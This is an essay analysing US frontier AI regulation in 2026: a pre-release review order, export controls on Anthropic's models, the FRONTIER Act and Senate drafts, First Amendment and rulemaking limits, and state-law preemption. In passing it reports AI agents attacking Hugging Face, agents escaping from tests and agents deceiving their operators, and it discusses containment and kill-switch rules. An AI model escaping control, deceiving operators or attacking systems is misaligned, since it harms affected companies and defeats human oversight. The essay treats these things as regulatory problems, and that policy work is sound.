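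Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although some press reports described them as a delay before public release. It also points out that the order neither defines those partners nor limits how long they can have the model to themselves. A developer that handed over a model on 1 September could give it to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and still have no date for selling it to anyone else. Exclusive access might suit a model like Mythos Preview, whose first users were repairing software, but the partners' advantage over their competitors grows the longer it lasts.

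On 12 June, before the review process was running, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users until 1 July. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The earlier June order had given the Commerce Department only an advisory role in designing the tests.

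Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

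The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does so alone. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which received a direct order. OpenAI accepted a request, and the think tank infers, plausibly but without proof, that it did so partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Brennan Center notes that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but would have to expect legal and financial retaliation. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes how officials treat models that worry them, but the public record does not show how they treat other models.

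### Legality, secrecy, favour and speed

Just Security argues that the president could not have made the review mandatory without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Export controls have a firmer legal basis, because Congress has given the executive branch powers over foreign commerce, but they are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. The terms of the 12 June order concerned foreign nationals, so they did not restrict American criminals.

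Keeping the government's test questions secret is easy to defend. If they were published, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn where to look for flaws. This doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how to challenge it. The Center for American Progress warns that, before an election, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

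Anthropic also had reason to suspect that a grudge had influenced the export controls. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the export controls, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell whether they were, because the government published neither its standards nor its evidence.

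Favouritism can also protect the leading developers as a group. The order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions nobody else. Just Security expects the largest companies to use this arrangement to keep competitors out, and notes that one law firm quickly advised companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) warned in May that a review before release would expand. China began in 2022 by making internet platforms register their algorithms. In 2023 it required security assessments for public AI services, and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that an American government could similarly move from asking for safeguards against hacking to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. China's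 example shows how a duty to register can turn into a veto. American developers can sue their government in independent courts, but that protection is much weaker if the conditions for approval are secret.

Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, the government's testing centre, a few weeks before release. This needs no new law, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. But a developer can refuse, or release a model that tested badly. The testing also stays voluntary only if officials don't threaten to use other powers, and the June order was voluntary too.

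The administration's defenders can say that it acted within days on a possible danger while Congress had passed nothing. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes a senior official who praised the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for "fixing a problem". But companies could not plan for decisions made case by case. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign access to America's best models undermined the government's own programme for exporting American AI.

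The review may be too quick. Government testers and a developer might disagree about how serious a flaw is, and even a repair they agree on can take more than 30 days. The government may also have too few testers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the tests, has lost a third of its staff under the administration.

### A power to stop a model in an emergency

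Some of the administration's critics would still let the government stop a model. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The events of June 2026 support this argument. A government that believes a model is dangerous will look for some power to use, and a law written for the purpose could set limits that export controls lack.

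Two House bills from July would let the federal government halt an AI model. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use either power to recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

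Stopping a model can also cause harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the June order arrived, so few important products can have depended on it. But if officials stopped a model that emergency departments had used for a year, hospitals could lose their triage tools within hours. An emergency law should therefore require officials to warn health, energy and financial regulators where time allows, and let those regulators keep essential uses running under supervision. A hospital's closely controlled access adds little risk if the danger is that strangers will use the model to build weapons, but even the hospital may have to switch the model off if the model itself is attacking computers.

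### What the Constitution allows

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether American courts would uphold a law requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. They expect the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to cover the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that it covers a model's weights, because weights are instructions to a machine rather than a way for people to exchange ideas.

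The law on this is unsettled. In the 1990s case *Bernstein v. Department of State*, Bernstein challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence to publish his encryption program. A district court treated the program as speech. Mark and Scher read the appeals court's decision as not extending this to object code, the form that only a machine reads. The decision never became binding on other courts.

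Even if a court treated a model as speech, a licence could survive with four safeguards. The arrangement of 2026 lacked most of them.

| Safeguard | The arrangement of 2026 | What a law could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | Published risk thresholds, with secret test questions |
| A prompt decision | Up to 30 days of government access, then no limit on the time with trusted partners | A date after which the developer may release the model |
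| Review by a court | No special procedure | A fast hearing before a judge who can see secret evidence |
| The government must justify a refusal | No stated burden of proof | A duty to show why the model is too dangerous |

A truly voluntary scheme would not need these safeguards. A court would have to decide whether developers could really refuse.

The outcome would also depend on what a licence tested. A rule against models that give instructions for making pathogens probably restricts speech because of its content, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proving that those organisations were about to attack the United States.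 A rule that does not depend on content, such as one on how securely developers isolate models during tests, should be easier to defend.

In 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Mark and Scher worried that some judges would find loss of control too abstract. The government could now show a court that agents do escape, though not that an escape has caused a catastrophe.

A licence that depended on a model's political opinions would be very hard to defend, because no comparable danger could justify it. The First Amendment therefore gives some protection against the abuse that Loesel fears, as long as developers can find out the licence's conditions.

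The government would have less power over research than over models. To stop someone publishing a paper on a new training method, it would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### Why a regulator needs a statute and unusual speed

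Mark and Scher see administrative law as a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech protections. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power plants away from coal. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general authority over the release of frontier models. They also advise against relying on the Defense Production Act, as President Biden's 2023 order did, because Congress wrote that law to secure supplies, not to restrict products. A court might also ask whether Congress intended export controls to be used to restrict which AI models Americans can use.

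Normal rulemaking is also slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the agency proposes it. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can therefore take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. A complex rule with 180 days for comments could take 360 days. AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a rule prompted by a new capability could easily take effect after the capability had spread.

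According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would give its regulator 180 days for each of three sets of rules and would still require public comment. Two full White House reviews would take up all 180 days. Mark and Scher note that Congress can exempt an agency from these reviews, either explicitly or by setting a deadline too short for them. An explicit exemption would be safer because it would leave developers less to dispute in court.

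Agencies can also skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency. An appeals court accepted this for a 2003 rule that let the government withdraw pilots' licences for security reasons, even though the attacks that prompted it had happened two years earlier. But an agency that rushes is more likely to ignore an important part of the problem or give reasons that contradict its evidence, and courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary for either mistake.

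### Who would test, and who could block

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would replace the informal arrangement with a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill was revised in November, but the details here are from the July version. In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were drafting a separate bill. Stan (2026) describes its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relying on a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who was not part of the three senators' talks, published a six-point framework that could become one or more bills.

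| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) | Cantwell framework (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | Outside reviewers; licensed private bodies for the largest developers | Still in dispute | Government and third parties, continuously |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Federal government, with a right to challenge it in court | Extra oversight of dangerous systems; enforcement undecided |
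| Risks inside the company | Emergency orders can suspend development | The reported blocking power concerns releases | Standards for agents that escape from tests; reports of unsafe self-improvement |
| Legal consequences | Fines and possible prison for breaching an emergency order | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Civil or criminal penalties under discussion |

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval for ordinary releases. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of serious incidents. Large developers would also need an outside reviewer to certify that they followed their own safety plan. Only very large developers would need a licensed private body to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. PRIA, a website that summarises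 bills, gives the threshold for very large developers as $5 billion in revenue. A company with $4 billion in revenue could therefore pass its audit by following an inadequate safety plan.

The bill seems to define an incident more broadly than Illinois does. The summary from Trahan's office lists loss of control without requiring death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia, also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules might prevent escapes that the government would otherwise only learn about through incident reports.

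The bill does much less to set up the regulator. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the private reviewers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates this position. With three sets of rules due in 180 days, the office would need staff from the first week. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious gap because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has hidden an incident.

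Senators mainly disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges". A Democratic aide suggested a sensible division in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Tests for biological or nuclear weapons may need national security expertise, while outside groups may know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape. The government also has weapons secrets that it could not share with most private testers.

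Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write the safety standards. Mark and Scher note that NIST can set standards but cannot enforce them or punish anyone, so Congress would have to give it new powers or name another agency to enforce the standards. Another Senate measure, reported in Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission, which already enforces consumer protection law, enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies.

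In a letter to senators published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups called for mandatory government standards and independent audits, with checks both before a company deploys a model internally and before public release. Signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

### What would remain of state law

Earlier drafts would have restricted the states more. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would displace state AI laws. Trahan agreed after learning what Mythos Preview could do.

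The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains that the draft would have left in place rules on deployment and use, laws that apply to everyone, and common-law remedies such as negligence suits. Under those terms, a patient could still sue over bad triage, and the states could continue their consumer protection cases against OpenAI.

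Federal duties would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks that covered internal use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standard. Trahan's office argued that having several enforcers of one standard would keep safety from depending on the federal government alone.

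Shared enforcement helps if a president's appointees neglect the law, but it can't make up for a law that is too weak. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn minimum standards into maximum ones and stop states from responding to new dangers. The three-year limit reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, since frontier models change a lot in three years.

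The line between development and use is also less clear than the draft suggests. Suppose a state requires chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users. The law concerns use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the state is regulating development. A federal law could prevent such disputes by displacing only state duties that cover the same catastrophic risks it does.

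The July bill moved in this direction. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would still displace state safeguards. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published by mid-September, so its reach was unclear.

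The three state frontier laws are so similar that one federal law could replace them with little loss of safety if it were at least as strong. For example, Illinois requires outside audits, so a federal law without them would weaken protection there. The stronger reason to let states go further is that Congress rarely updates its laws quickly. California had a frontier statute in 2025, and more than a year later Congress was still debating one.

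### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Some developers have asked for stricter rules than Congress has proposed. In June, OpenAI suggested an outside evaluator that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that most of what OpenAI's regime would need does not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests.

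Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

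Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules its challengers can't afford. The suspicion is fair, since assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more.

The waiting period, by contrast, would set the leading companies back most. A company whose best model speeds up its research would lose two or three months of that help, while a competitor with a weaker model could carry on and catch up. Whether the plan favours Anthropic therefore depends on which companies each duty covers. Congress could exempt small developers from the routine paperwork and still apply the waiting period and the blocking power to any company with a dangerous enough model.

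The current arrangement is also open to regulatory capture. Under the June order, leading developers help write an unpublished framework and help choose who gets early access. If a public rule favoured large companies, their competitors could at least challenge it.

### Where to put each power

Proposals for a frontier regulator often give it the power to test models, set standards and stop releases. This makes an emergency response faster, but a politician who controls the regulator controls all three powers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules, and could also suspend a model. The Brennan Center notes that Congress could instead create and fund an independent authority. Its members would be harder to pressure, but they might take longer to agree, which matters if AI agents are already attacking other companies' computers.

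A time limit would ease this conflict. Officials could stop a model for a few days on their own judgement, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint would allow, but would then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. The judge would decide only whether the regulator's evidence met the legal standard, without making a fresh assessment of the model's danger. The regulator would need to record its reasons and show them to the developer, with secret details removed if necessary. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a deadline and a hearing in June, and the government would have had a chance to prove that it was not retaliating.

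Courts should also continue to compensate people harmed by approved models, because approval shows only that a model passed certain tests. States are well placed to protect consumers, workers and children, where they already have laws and experience, and to enforce federal frontier rules if the federal government won't. They are less well placed to test models for weapons risks, because those tests depend on secrets the federal government holds.

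Medical and financial regulators need information from the frontier regulator more than they need a vote on releases. If the FDA vetoed a general-purpose model because the model ranked emergency patients badly, programmers and translators would lose it too. The FDA would do better to refuse permission only for a triage tool that uses the model. The frontier regulator should have to tell the FDA when it learns of a fault affecting patients, and an agency that suspends a model should know which hospitals are using it.
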